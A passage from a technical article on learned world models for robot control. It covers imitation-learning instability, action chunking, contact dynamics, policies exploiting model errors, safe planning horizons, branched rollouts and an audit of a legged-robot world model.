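$$(\hat\theta - \theta)^\top H\,(\hat\theta - \theta) + \text{terms of third order},$$

where $\hat\theta$ and $\theta$ are the estimated and true parameters, and the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the real cost with respect to the model's parameters. $H$ shows which parameters deserve careful measurement. The size of the noise in linear quadratic control would get a weight of zero, since it appears nowhere in the formula for $k$, and a model can have it completely wrong and still produce the best controller. *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of smooth models. Bozkurt, Mahajan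 and colleagues (2026) bound the loss when a controller treats an estimate of the state as the state itself, in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, again for smooth costs and dynamics.

### When the policy destabilises the robot

The quadratic law holds only if the policy keeps the real system stable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how a learner can fail to find such a policy even when its training error is tiny. The paper studies imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions with no further access to the robot. The error is therefore in the policy, not in a dynamics model, but the argument depends on what the learner does not know about the dynamics.

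The proof uses a pair of systems with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. With the construction's one free parameter at its largest value, they are

$$\text{growing: } \; x' = 1.5x + 0.75y + u_x, \quad y' = -0.75x + u_y$$

$$\text{flipping: } \; x' = -0.875x + 0.75y + u_x, \quad y' = u_y$$

Both systems are stable without any control. In the growing system, a deviation in $x$ pushes $y$ the other way, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back. Each system has an expert that brings it to zero in one step. If every demonstration starts with $x = 0$, the two experts act identically. Both command $u_x = -0.75y$ and bring their systems to rest, so the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it faces.

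An imitator that copies this command cancels the pull of $y$ on $x$ that kept the growing system stable. It must then respond to deviations in $x$ by itself, with some command $u_x = gx$ that no demonstration contains. At each step, the growing system multiplies a deviation by $1.5 + g$ and the flipping system multiplies it by $-0.875 + g$. These factors differ by 2.375, so for any $g$ at least one has a size of about 1.19 or more, which makes a deviation more than 5,000 times larger over 50 steps.

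Simchowitz and colleagues build this pair into smooth nonlinear systems in which the learner always makes some small initial error in $x$. For any learner restricted to smooth policies that react only to the current state, with randomness that does not depend on that state, there is a system on which the execution error exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows like $1.05^H$, up to a ceiling. For the 150 steps of an insertion, $1.05^H$ is about 1,500. If the systems may be unstable without control, the factor grows like $2^H$ whatever the learning method. This stronger result requires a state with enough dimensions, but 24 are enough for ten steps, and $2^{10}$ is 1,024. In their simulations of the stable construction, the execution error rose during training while the validation error fell, and random commands beat every learned policy.

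A policy trained inside a model can fail in the same way. Suppose engineers fit a world model to those demonstrations and get the flipping system, but the robot is the growing one. The model's one-step error is zero on every recording, yet the policy that is optimal in the model multiplies a real deviation in $x$ by 2.375 at each step. This does not contradict the quadratic law, because the law's $\varepsilon$ is the error in the parameters, which is huge here. It goes undetected because a low prediction error on recordings limits $\varepsilon$ only in the directions that the recordings cover. More encouragingly for model-based methods, Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knew the true dynamics could consider only the policies that stabilise them, and so avoid exponential growth.

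### More varied data and longer commitments

One remedy is to record what happens off the expert's path. In the example, a single demonstration with a small push in $x$ would identify the system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple method that adds random noise to the expert's commands during some demonstrations, records the commands without the noise, and trains on a mixture of noisy and clean runs. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert keeps the system stable, the squared error of the trajectory then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, even if the system is unstable without control.

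Their other remedy changes the policy. In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out several of them before the next observation. This reduces feedback, but if the system is stable by itself, a deviation dies away without correction. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks keep the errors within a constant factor of the imitation error, whatever the horizon. The proof treats the chunk as the result of running a policy in some internal model. The policy has to be stable in that model, but the model need not be close to the real dynamics.

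If the flipping system is the real one and the growing system is the model, a policy that replans at every step multiplies a deviation in $x$ by 2.375 each time. With chunks of ten commands, the model predicts that the first command removes the deviation, so the other nine are zero. The real deviation rises to 2.6 times its original size, then shrinks on its own to 0.91 times by the time the policy replans. Chunks of nine would be too short, because the deviation would still be slightly larger than at the start.

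The same practice is dangerous when the real system is unstable. If the true $a$ is 1.1 and the model's is 1.2, replanning at every step shrinks a deviation to 0.31 of its size per step. Carrying out 20 planned commands before measuring again leaves 0.97 of the deviation, and carrying out 21 increases it to 1.07 times its original size. Zhang and colleagues saw both effects in simulation. Longer chunks of planned commands sharply raised success on a task of hanging a tool on a frame, where a low-level controller tracks the commanded hand position. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a running robot without such a controller.

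It is less clear whether robot arms meet the stability condition in practice. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this on twelve simulated tasks by disturbing one action slightly, replaying the rest and measuring how fast the deviation grew. In most states the growth was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the others, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy replan at every step rarely made a growing deviation clearly shrink. The growth was mild, however. In human demonstrations of picking up a can, the median deviation grew by about 0.9% per step, or 24% over the 24 steps of the test. The stability condition also permits some initial growth, and most of the measured growth came early, so the results weaken the case that the condition holds but do not refute it.

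Chunking also has benefits that don't depend on stability, so its popularity is weak evidence for the theory. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that policies which choose one action at a time, from an observation several steps old, matched or beat chunking on a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks. Human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. Lazzati and colleagues attribute chunking's remaining advantage in other settings to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns many relations between past observations and present actions.

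### Contact breaks the smoothness

The quadratic law and the guarantee for noisy demonstrations both assume smooth dynamics. Contact is not smooth. In *ContactNets*, Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) give the usual description of it, with $\phi$ for the gap between two surfaces and $\lambda$ for the force that pushes them apart:

$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \phi\,\lambda = 0.$$

Either the gap between two surfaces or the contact force between them must be zero, so the force does not build up gradually as they approach, and the velocity jumps at touchdown. When Pfrommer and colleagues tossed a 10 cm acrylic cube onto wood, the impacts were over within one frame of their 148-frames-per-second cameras, or about 7 milliseconds. A policy that acts 15 times a second cannot react during such an impact and can respond only afterward.

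Friction has a similar threshold. Suppose a peg presses on the wall of its hole with 20 newtons, and the model uses a friction coefficient of 0.30. In the model, the peg starts to slide at 6.0 newtons, so a policy penalized for effort may learn to push with 6.1. If the real coefficient is 0.31, the peg needs 6.2 newtons and doesn't move. An error of 3% makes the task fail, while the same error in the other direction has almost no effect. Small errors can matter this much because the optimum doesn't lie at a flat minimum. A policy that pushes harder when the peg fails to move would recover, but it needs to have encountered stuck pegs in training.

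Contact also makes the model harder to learn. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) isolated this effect in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*. They simulated a die rolling on ground of three stiffnesses, added measurement noise of about a millimetre, and trained neural networks to predict the motion. Over a third of a second, networks trained on 5,000 rolls on the hardest ground made less accurate predictions than networks trained on 50 rolls on the softest. Hard contact is also intrinsically harder to predict from noisy measurements, but that explains only part of the gap, because the true simulator, started from the same noisy states, had errors at least ten times smaller than the networks'. Parmar and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the tendency of neural network training to produce smooth functions, which blur sudden changes. The problem is probably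 worse for real robots, because real hard surfaces barely deform, while even the hardest simulated ground let the 100 mm die sink in by 12 mm.

The real cube tosses support this. A standard network, given the exact physics of free flight and asked to learn only the contact forces, predicted a cube that sank into the table by more than 20% of its width on average, and more data barely helped. Pfrommer and colleagues had a second model learn the gap $\phi$ instead, which is a smooth function even though the force is not, and then computed the force from the contact rules. Its predicted cube sank in by just under 2%. Hand-built simulators have the right structure but are still inaccurate. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) tuned three of them to recordings of a tossed cube, and their average position errors were between 13.5% and 25.1% of the cube's width.

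Recent models mostly keep the rules of contact in the equations and learn what remains:

- Ataei, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *FlashNeRD*, compute where bodies touch with ordinary geometry and learn the robot's response. A planner that used this model got a robot onto all six test platforms, against one for an earlier model that allowed contact only at fixed points.
- *DynaMimic* (2026) learns the contact forces of a humanoid, forces them to respect the friction limit, and calculates the motion from them.
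- *STRIDE* (2026) predicts the ground forces on walking robots with errors of about 13% of the nominal force for a quadruped and 8% for a humanoid.

Sensing can also help. In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026), explicit contact information lowered prediction errors and made long rollouts more stable. Hochlehnert and Sæmundsson (2021) found that idealised touch sensing was a key part of the approach in *Learning Contact Dynamics using Physically Structured Neural Networks*. An 8% force error may be harmless for a walking robot that corrects its balance at every step, but the friction example shows that 3% can be too much near a threshold.

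Contact can also remove errors. A peg that rests on a plate is at the height of the plate, whatever the model predicted. A robot can use this deliberately by pressing parts against surfaces whose positions it knows.

### Hard tolerances

A quadratic cost treats errors of 0.04 mm and 0.06 mm as nearly equal, but a peg with 0.05 mm of room on each side goes in with the first error but not the second. Suppose the robot lowers the peg without searching by touch, and its position error along one axis is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. The chance of success is the probability that the error is no more than 0.05 mm in either direction. For a round hole, errors along both axes count, so the chance is lower.

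| tolerance | one axis | round hole, both axes |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.4 mm | 95% | 86% |
| ±0.2 mm | 68% | 39% |
| ±0.05 mm | 20% | 3% |

Every row has the same controller, model and average squared error, but the robot looks reliable at ±0.4 mm and broken at ±0.05 mm. The benefit of an improvement also depends on the tolerance. Halving the standard deviation always cuts the squared error to a quarter, but at ±0.05 mm on one axis it raises success only from 20% to 38%. Reaching 95% there requires a standard deviation of 0.025 mm, an eighth of the original.

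Trying again helps only if the error changes between attempts. Take two robots whose typical error on one axis is 0.1 mm, with a tolerance of ±0.05 mm. One has no systematic offset and a scatter of 0.1 mm. It succeeds in 38% of single attempts and almost always within ten. The other always aims 0.1 mm to the side, with a scatter of only 0.02 mm. It succeeds in 0.6% of single attempts and has a 6% chance of at least one success in ten. A miscalibrated camera or a wrong mass in the model produces a repeating error like the second robot's. With this kind of offset, more repeatable hardware makes success even less likely. The robot has to move its target between attempts, as in the spiral search of Nguyen and colleagues, or feel where the edge of the hole is.

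## Why policies exploit the errors of their model

Engineers usually measure a model's error on recordings, at states that an earlier policy or a human operator visited. When a policy is trained in the model, however, the algorithm searches for the actions with the highest predicted return. A predicted return can be high because the actions work or because the model's errors inflate it, and the algorithm cannot tell which from the model alone.

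Suppose a training algorithm compares two policies for the peg in a simulator with soft contacts. One slides the peg over the plate until it finds the hole, which takes four seconds. The other presses the peg hard against the rim and needs only two seconds, because the simulated peg sinks a little into the metal and slips past the edge. The real peg usually jams there. With invented success rates, and the same discounting as in the earlier insertion task, the values are:

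| policy | success in the model | value in the model | real success | real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| searching | 90% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.47 |
| pushing | 95% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.07 |

Training selects the pushing policy, for which the model's error is 0.63. An engineer who checks the model beforehand with the searching policy finds an error of less than 0.03 and has good reason to trust it.

Policies can exploit a model's errors even when the model has no systematic bias. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies all have a real value of 0.5, and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is about 0.66. When the candidates differ in real value, a mediocre policy with a large positive error can get a higher estimate than a good one.

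Optimization also tends to lead policies into states that the data rarely cover. Ross and Bagnell (2012) point out in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model can badly underestimate the cost of such states, which leads the learned policy to favor them.

The damage from exploiting model errors depends on the search method. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra et al., 2025) compares two planners that use a learned world model to plan movements through a simulated maze. It measures how far the predicted distance to the goal differs from the distance in the simulator. The first planner followed the model's gradients, adjusting all the actions in the direction that lowered the predicted distance. Its plans looked good in the model but failed in the simulator. The second sampled many action sequences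 and concentrated on the best ones, and showed almost no such gap. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that following gradients leads more easily into states outside the training data, and that the model's predictions change too erratically with the actions for gradients to be a good guide.

### Reversed order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the example of the two pegs into a definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, $A$ and $B$, that it ranks in the wrong order:

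$$V^A > V^B \quad\text{but}\quad \hat V^B > \hat V^A.$$

Under this definition, whether a model is exploitable depends on the task, the set of allowed policies, and whether the model ranks those policies correctly. A model that overrates every policy by the same large amount still ranks them correctly, so it is not exploitable. Even tiny errors can make a model exploitable if they change the ranking.

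The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies that contains at least one policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, every model is exploitable unless it is *trivial*, meaning it gives all policies the same value, or *equivalent*, meaning it ranks all policies exactly as reality does.

The proof depends on how a small change in the policy affects its value in the model and in reality. If, at some policy, the direction of steepest improvement in the model differs from the direction in reality, then some small change helps in the model and hurts in reality. A step along that change and a step against it give two policies whose order in the model is the reverse of their order in reality. Otherwise, the two directions agree throughout the set. With finitely many states, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials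 in its action probabilities, and for such functions agreement in a small region implies agreement everywhere, so the model is equivalent.

The theorem still holds when training is restricted to policies within any chosen margin of the best one, or to policies that are almost deterministic.

However, it gives no minimum size for the reversal. The controllers of the previous section show that the reversal can be small, although their states are continuous and the theorem does not formally cover them. In the real system, with $a = 1.1$, the gain designed from the model with $a = 1.2$ costs 1.4% more than the best gain. In the model, the designed gain has the lower cost, 1.952 against 1.984 for the gain that is best in the real system. The model is therefore exploitable by the definition, even though trusting it raises the real cost by only 1.4%.

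*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds on earlier work about *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on a flawed reward. For any finite list of policies, under mild conditions, there is another reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the original and never reverses the original's ranking of any two policies. The paper shows that no such guarantee holds for dynamics. Its counterexample has two states and three policies: one collects the full reward in both states, one collects nothing, and one collects the full reward in only one state. Every possible dynamics model ranks these three policies in the same order, so no non-equivalent model exists.

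This counterexample is harmless because every model ranks the policies in it correctly. The missing guarantee is therefore more a gap in the theory than a reason to distrust short lists. If the policies on a finite list all have different real values, a model ranks them correctly if its error on each policy is less than half the smallest difference between any two of those values. An engineer who picks from ten trained policies is in a better position than an algorithm that adjusts millions of weights.

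### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are nearly unavoidable, the paper also defines a weaker property. A model is *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if some pair of policies is in reversed order and both differences, the real one and the predicted one, exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. As in the simulation lemma, $\delta$ is the model's largest error in total variation distance, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model is then not $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as

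$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the pair $A$, $B$ violated the claim, the two differences would add up to $(V^A - \hat V^A) + (\hat V^B - V^B) > 2\varepsilon$. Each bracket is at most Lobel and Parr's bound, so that bound would have to exceed $\varepsilon$. $H$ is the effective horizon at which the bound equals $\varepsilon$.

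For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is $\sqrt{0 + 400} = 20$ and $H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11$. The discount factor is then about 0.909 and the best possible return is 11, so the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is about 9% of that return. At 15 decisions a second, 11 steps last about 0.7 seconds.

| $\delta$ | safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ | at 15 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps | 0.1 s |
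| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.7 s |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 2.2 s |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 6.7 s |

Extending the horizon about tenfold, from 11 to 101 steps, requires a model 100 times more accurate. Part of this increase is due to the fixed tolerance, which is 9% of the best return at 11 steps but only 1% at 101. If the tolerance stayed at 9% of the best return, a model ten times more accurate would be enough.

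The loss in real performance can exceed the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls. It never falls under one policy and falls with probability 0.02 per step under another, but the model predicts 0.01 for both. Then $\delta$ is 0.01, and at the safe horizon of 11 the real values are 11 and 9.2. The model gives both policies a value of 10, so training may choose the worse one and lose 1.8, well above $\varepsilon$. This is not an $\varepsilon$-exploitation because the model's value for the worse policy is not more than 1 higher than its value for the better one. For the policy that is best in the model, the lemma guarantees only that the loss stays below $2\varepsilon$.

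Any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same $\delta$. The paper proves this with a robot that has two actions, one safe and one that leads to a fall with probability $\delta$, and a model that confuses the two. Most models do better than this worst case. In two exploitable examples with three states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem allowed for reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52. In a third example, the model ranked all the tested policies correctly, although the theorem allowed for a reversal of up to 5.58.

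The paper leaves continuous states and partial observations to future work, and robots have both. Even if the formula carried over unchanged, it would be of little use for precise machines. As with the simulation lemma, a deterministic prediction that is off by any distance, even 0.01 mm, has a $\delta$ of 1, which makes the safe horizon $1 + \varepsilon$. The single $\delta$ is also the worst error anywhere, including in states that no reasonable policy visits.

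Lowering $\gamma$ to follow the theorem would also change the task. At $\gamma = 0.909$, a successful insertion after ten seconds, or 150 steps, has a discounted value of less than one millionth, so success and failure would be worth almost the same in training.

### Collecting data where the policy goes

Ross and Bagnell start from the procedure many engineers would follow, which is to collect recordings, fit a model, find the policy that performs best in the model and run it. A policy's *mismatch factor* is the largest ratio, over all combinations of state and action, between how often the combination occurs under the policy and how often it occurs in the recordings. If hard contact with the rim makes up 20% of the pushing policy's steps but only 0.1% of the recorded ones, the factor is at least 200.

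The guarantee for the simple procedure limits how much worse the learned policy can perform than a good policy, such as an expert's. The limit is the model's average error on the recordings, multiplied by a constant that depends on $\gamma$ and by the mean of the two policies' mismatch factors. The good policy's factor can be kept small by recording the expert. The learned policy's factor is harder to control, because nobody knows which states that policy will visit until training has finished. It can be arbitrarily large even when the model's average error on the recordings is tiny.

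Their remedy repeats the procedure in rounds:

1. Find the best policy in the current model.
2. Collect new data from the real system, half by running this policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's runs.
3. Add the data to everything collected so far, refit the model and start again.

In every round, half of the new data come from the policy's own runs, so anything the policy does is at most twice as common in its runs as in that round's data. The guarantee therefore no longer depends on the learned policy's mismatch factor, only on the good policy's. If the pushing policy jams on the real plate, the next model is trained on data that include those jams.

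Ross and Bagnell's guarantee applies to the best policy from all the rounds, or to one chosen at random. It does not cover the last round's policy, though that is often as good. The guarantee also requires that the algorithm solve each model's control problem well and that some model in the chosen class fit the pooled data. If no model fits, the engineer learns that the class is too simple. With the simple procedure, by contrast, a model can fit the recordings well and still produce a bad policy.

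The share of exploration data matters most when no available model fits the dynamics everywhere. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used the expert's runs only in the first round. As the policy's own data accumulate, the model can fit them better by becoming less accurate on the expert's states, and the algorithm may never detect that a better manoeuvre exists. In simulated helicopter tests, Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off. The half-and-half method learned to hover and to fly a circling manoeuvre with each of three exploration sources, whereas the simple procedure hovered well with only one. The half-and-half method also found a good controller in a test where the simulated helicopter responded with a delay that the linear models could not represent.

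Robot researchers now use the same idea with learned video models. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained policies that exploited their world model, ran them on a real humanoid, and refitted the model to the recordings. After seven rounds, which added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5, a policy trained in the model grasped and lifted a box in 8 of 10 real trials. Their real-robot comparisons varied other parts of the system, so they do not show how much the seven rounds contributed.

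More data of this kind does not always help. Agrawal and colleagues retrained their world model on the true outcomes of the gradient planner's own plans, and the planner did not improve. They suggest that the planner was getting stuck in poor solutions. If so, Ross and Bagnell's guarantee does not apply, because it assumes that the planner finds good ones. Training the model on perturbed states and actions smoothed its predictions and worked much better. The gradient planner then matched or beat the sampling planner in a tenth of the time.

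On a robot, step 2 also requires running policies that are likely to fail, at some risk to the hardware. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the model without the robot. A person compares two imagined rollouts and picks the more realistic one, and the method concentrates these comparisons where the model is most uncertain. In a simulated 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. A program that knew the true maze made the comparisons, so the result shows what error-free answers can achieve. People can easily spot a robot walking through a wall, but they can't see that a peg is 0.01 mm out of place.

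### Short rollouts from real states

The safe horizon ties the length of the task to the accuracy of the model. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) removes this link with an algorithm called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO trains the policy on *branched rollouts*, in which the current policy runs in the model for $k$ steps from a state that the real system has visited.

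Starting from recorded states has a cost of its own, because an older policy reached them. Let $q$ be the largest total variation distance between the action choices of the old and the current policy, and let $\delta$ now be the model's average error at the states the current policy visits. For rewards of at most 1, their bound on how far the real return can fall short of the return estimated from branched rollouts simplifies to

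$$2\left[\frac{\gamma^k q}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\delta}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The first term shrinks as the rollout gets longer, and the second grows. Adding a step to a $k$-step rollout lowers the bound only while $\gamma^k q > \delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $q = 0.1$, the best rollout length is 69 steps if $\delta$ is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more.

Engineers cannot measure $\delta$ in advance, because the data come from the old policy. A worst-case estimate adds $2q$, for the change of policy, to the model's error on the old data. This makes $\delta$ always larger than $q$, so the best rollout length is always zero and the theory never favours using a model. Janner and colleagues therefore trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and measured the model's error on each new version. The error rose as the policy changed, but more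 slowly when the model had been trained on more data, which is their reason for using short rollouts.

This argument relies on typical behaviour and does not extend to precise machines without new measurements. For a nearly deterministic arm, $\delta$ is again close to 1, and the formula gives zero steps.

Short rollouts can still serve a long task because the algorithm also learns a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of taking an action in a state. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the critic's training target as the predicted reward of one step plus the discounted value that a slowly updated copy of the critic assigns to the next state. In a ten-second insertion of 150 steps, the model might predict five steps from the approach, five from first contact and five from when the tip enters the hole. Training the critic passes the value of success back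 from the last stretch to the first, so no rollout has to cover the whole task.

In simulated tasks with running and hopping robots, MBPO learned much faster than methods without a model. On a four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 environment steps as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the model-free algorithm it builds on, did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model predicted the hopper reasonably well for 200 steps, but training on rollouts of that length gave worse results, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. Janner and colleagues found that the final hopping policy's returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated. In the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate returns, whereas exploitation would lead it to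 overestimate them.

Short rollouts do not protect against every fault in the model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, report that MBPO did no better than an untrained policy on seven of fifteen tasks in another set of simulated benchmarks. Compounding error cannot explain these failures, because the rollouts were only one step long. One cause was that the network predicted rewards and next states together, and errors in the much larger state values outweighed errors in the rewards. The predicted rewards collapsed towards zero, so the critic gave every action a low value. Another was that the network predicted changes in state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions more uncertain on those tasks. With both faults corrected, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven. Two later methods based on MBPO had the same faults, although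 they filter out uncertain predictions.

Later methods keep the branched rollout but change its length. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length to where the model seems reliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that a successor stops a rollout when too much uncertainty has accumulated, which allows up to about 50 steps, and that another method reaches 100 by resampling doubtful predictions. TD-MPC uses the idea for planning by searching a few steps ahead in the model and relying on a learned value function for everything after that (*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, 2026). MOPO and MOReL apply model rollouts to fixed datasets and penalize uncertain predictions.

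Longer rollouts are attractive because very short ones have their own problems. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* shows that short rollouts produce a short-sighted policy unless a value function estimates the rewards that come after them. With a value function, the policy depends on its estimates at the states where the rollouts end. When training uses only a fixed dataset, many of these states may never serve as starting points, so nothing corrects the estimates there. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes how this leads to strong overestimation even if the model is perfect. The policy then exploits the errors of the value function instead of the errors of the model.

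## Experiments on world models where the true dynamics are known

Janner and colleagues (2019) got their best hopping policies from rollouts of at most 15 steps. In *Robotic World Model* (2025), Li, Krause and Hutter trained walking policies on 100-step rollouts of a neural network, and the policies ran on two real robots without further training. Researchers also test world models against a physics simulator, whose dynamics they know exactly, to find out why such policies work or fail.

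### Training a model on its own predictions

One of the two robots is ANYmal D, which has four legs and 12 joint motors. Its world model predicts 45 numbers, including the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of every joint. A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of its inputs, processes the last 32 observations and actions, which cover 0.64 seconds at 50 steps a second.

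Engineers usually train such a network by *teacher forcing*. It receives the recorded state at every step and predicts the next one, so it never meets its own mistakes. Li and colleagues made the network predict eight steps in a row, with each prediction as an input to the next, and minimised the average error

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} L(\hat o_{t+k},\, o_{t+k}),$$

where $L$ measures the distance between the predicted observation $\hat o$ and the recorded one $o$. (Their formula also allows a smaller weight on later steps.) Training adjusts the network through all eight predictions, so a mistake that later steps amplify costs more than one that fades.

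Li and colleagues trained a world model on its own predictions. On simulated tasks with an arm, a quadruped and a humanoid, this gave smaller errors over long rollouts than teacher forcing did. The model also beat other architectures trained by teacher forcing. Dreamer's architecture did about as well as theirs when they trained it on its own predictions too, which suggests that the training method matters more than the network.

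They then trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In each iteration, they collected new simulator data with the current policy, refitted the network and ran the policy in it for 100 steps from recorded states. At first the network predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave, because the policy was exploiting small errors in the network. The predicted and simulated rewards later converged, which is consistent with the new data correcting the network in the states where the policy had exploited its errors.

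On hardware, the policy earned a tracking reward of 0.90 ± 0.04, which measures how closely the robot follows a commanded speed. A policy trained with PPO directly in a physics simulator earned 0.90 ± 0.03. The world model needed 6 million simulated steps and PPO needed 250 million, but pretraining the world model took 50 minutes and the whole PPO run took only ten. Because the 6 million steps came from a simulator, the network inherits the simulator's reality gap, and the hardware result is weak evidence about how it would learn from a real robot. Li and colleagues also report that training without pretraining the network remained difficult, because policies exploited the network's errors while exploring.

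In November 2026 Singh, an independent researcher, published a check of these claims in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026). Singh worked without a GPU, mostly on a 2017 laptop. Before training anything, Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs and gradients matched the released code exactly. The only released recording holds ten simulated episodes of 20 seconds each, all of ANYmal D trotting on flat ground. Singh trained networks on eight episodes, tested them on the other two, and repeated this until every episode had been used for testing once.

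| steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| error with teacher forcing, divided by error with eight-step training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Teacher forcing was about 10% more accurate than eight-step training at predicting one step ahead, but it was better on only six of the ten episodes. At 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, eight-step training was more accurate on all ten. After two seconds, in which the robot walked 1.5 m, the position error was 0.84 m for the teacher-forced network and 0.51 m for the eight-step network. Both errors are larger than the 0.45 m that results from assuming that the robot keeps its last measured velocity.

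To see why the order reverses, Singh started two copies of a network from almost identical internal states, gave both the same commands and measured how fast they drifted apart. The gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second in networks trained one step ahead and shrank at 0.43 per second in networks trained on eight steps. These rates correspond to per-step values of 1.012 and 0.991 for the multiplier $a$ in the earlier scalar example. Over a 100-step rollout, a small error grows to 3.4 times its size in the networks trained one step ahead and shrinks to 0.42 times its size in the others.

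A network that damps its errors can still be wrong, because it may settle on a motion that the robot does not make. Of 17 networks that predicted worse over 100 steps than a forecast of no change, 15 did not amplify errors. The network that Li and colleagues released amplifies errors at 0.70 per second but is still accurate. It was trained on about 750 times as much data as Singh's networks, possibly including the test episodes.

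### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Refitting the network with the current policy's data requires a simulator or a robot that can afford to fall. For cases with only a fixed set of recordings, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, gave the network five output heads, which each predict the next observation from the same internal state. The average of the five becomes the next input. Their disagreement $u$ lowers the reward that the policy receives:

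$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u.$$

The heads tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to disagree elsewhere. In the earlier example of the peg that presses through a simulated rim, the pushing policy would lose its advantage if the heads disagreed about hard contact, but they might agree if they had all learned the same wrong rule.

When the weight $\lambda$ was small, policies earned high rewards in the model but failed on the true dynamics. With a large weight, the robot often stood still or made only minor movements, because the heads' predictions agreed for those behaviours. Li and colleagues got the best results with a weight of 1.

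On hardware, a policy whose world model was trained only on simulated data earned a tracking reward of 0.82. The reward was 0.91 when the training data included 200,000 steps recorded on the real robot, but 0.59 when it included 600,000. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of failures in the real recordings.

Singh measured how well the disagreement reflects the true error. Over 100-step rollouts of the released network, the two had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical ordering of the predictions. Part of this correlation arises because both grow along any rollout, but it was still 0.42 when Singh compared predictions within the same rollout and at similar depth.

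The disagreement between the five heads was far too small. If a standard deviation is correct and errors are normally distributed, about 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. At 100 steps, the spread of the heads covered only 4.6%. To cover 68%, the spread would need to be 6.6 times larger at the first step, 31 times at step 100 and 42 times at step 368.

If the factor were constant, a larger $\lambda$ would make up for it. It grows along the rollout, however, so a weight that suits the first step is almost five times too weak at the hundredth. Singh found two causes for this at long horizons:

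- The heads share 89% of their parameters and a single internal state, so they can disagree only about what that state already contains. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still much too confident.
- Every head receives the average prediction as its next input. The spread at step 100 therefore measures disagreement about one more step from a common starting point, and the uncertainty of the 99 steps before is lost. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%.

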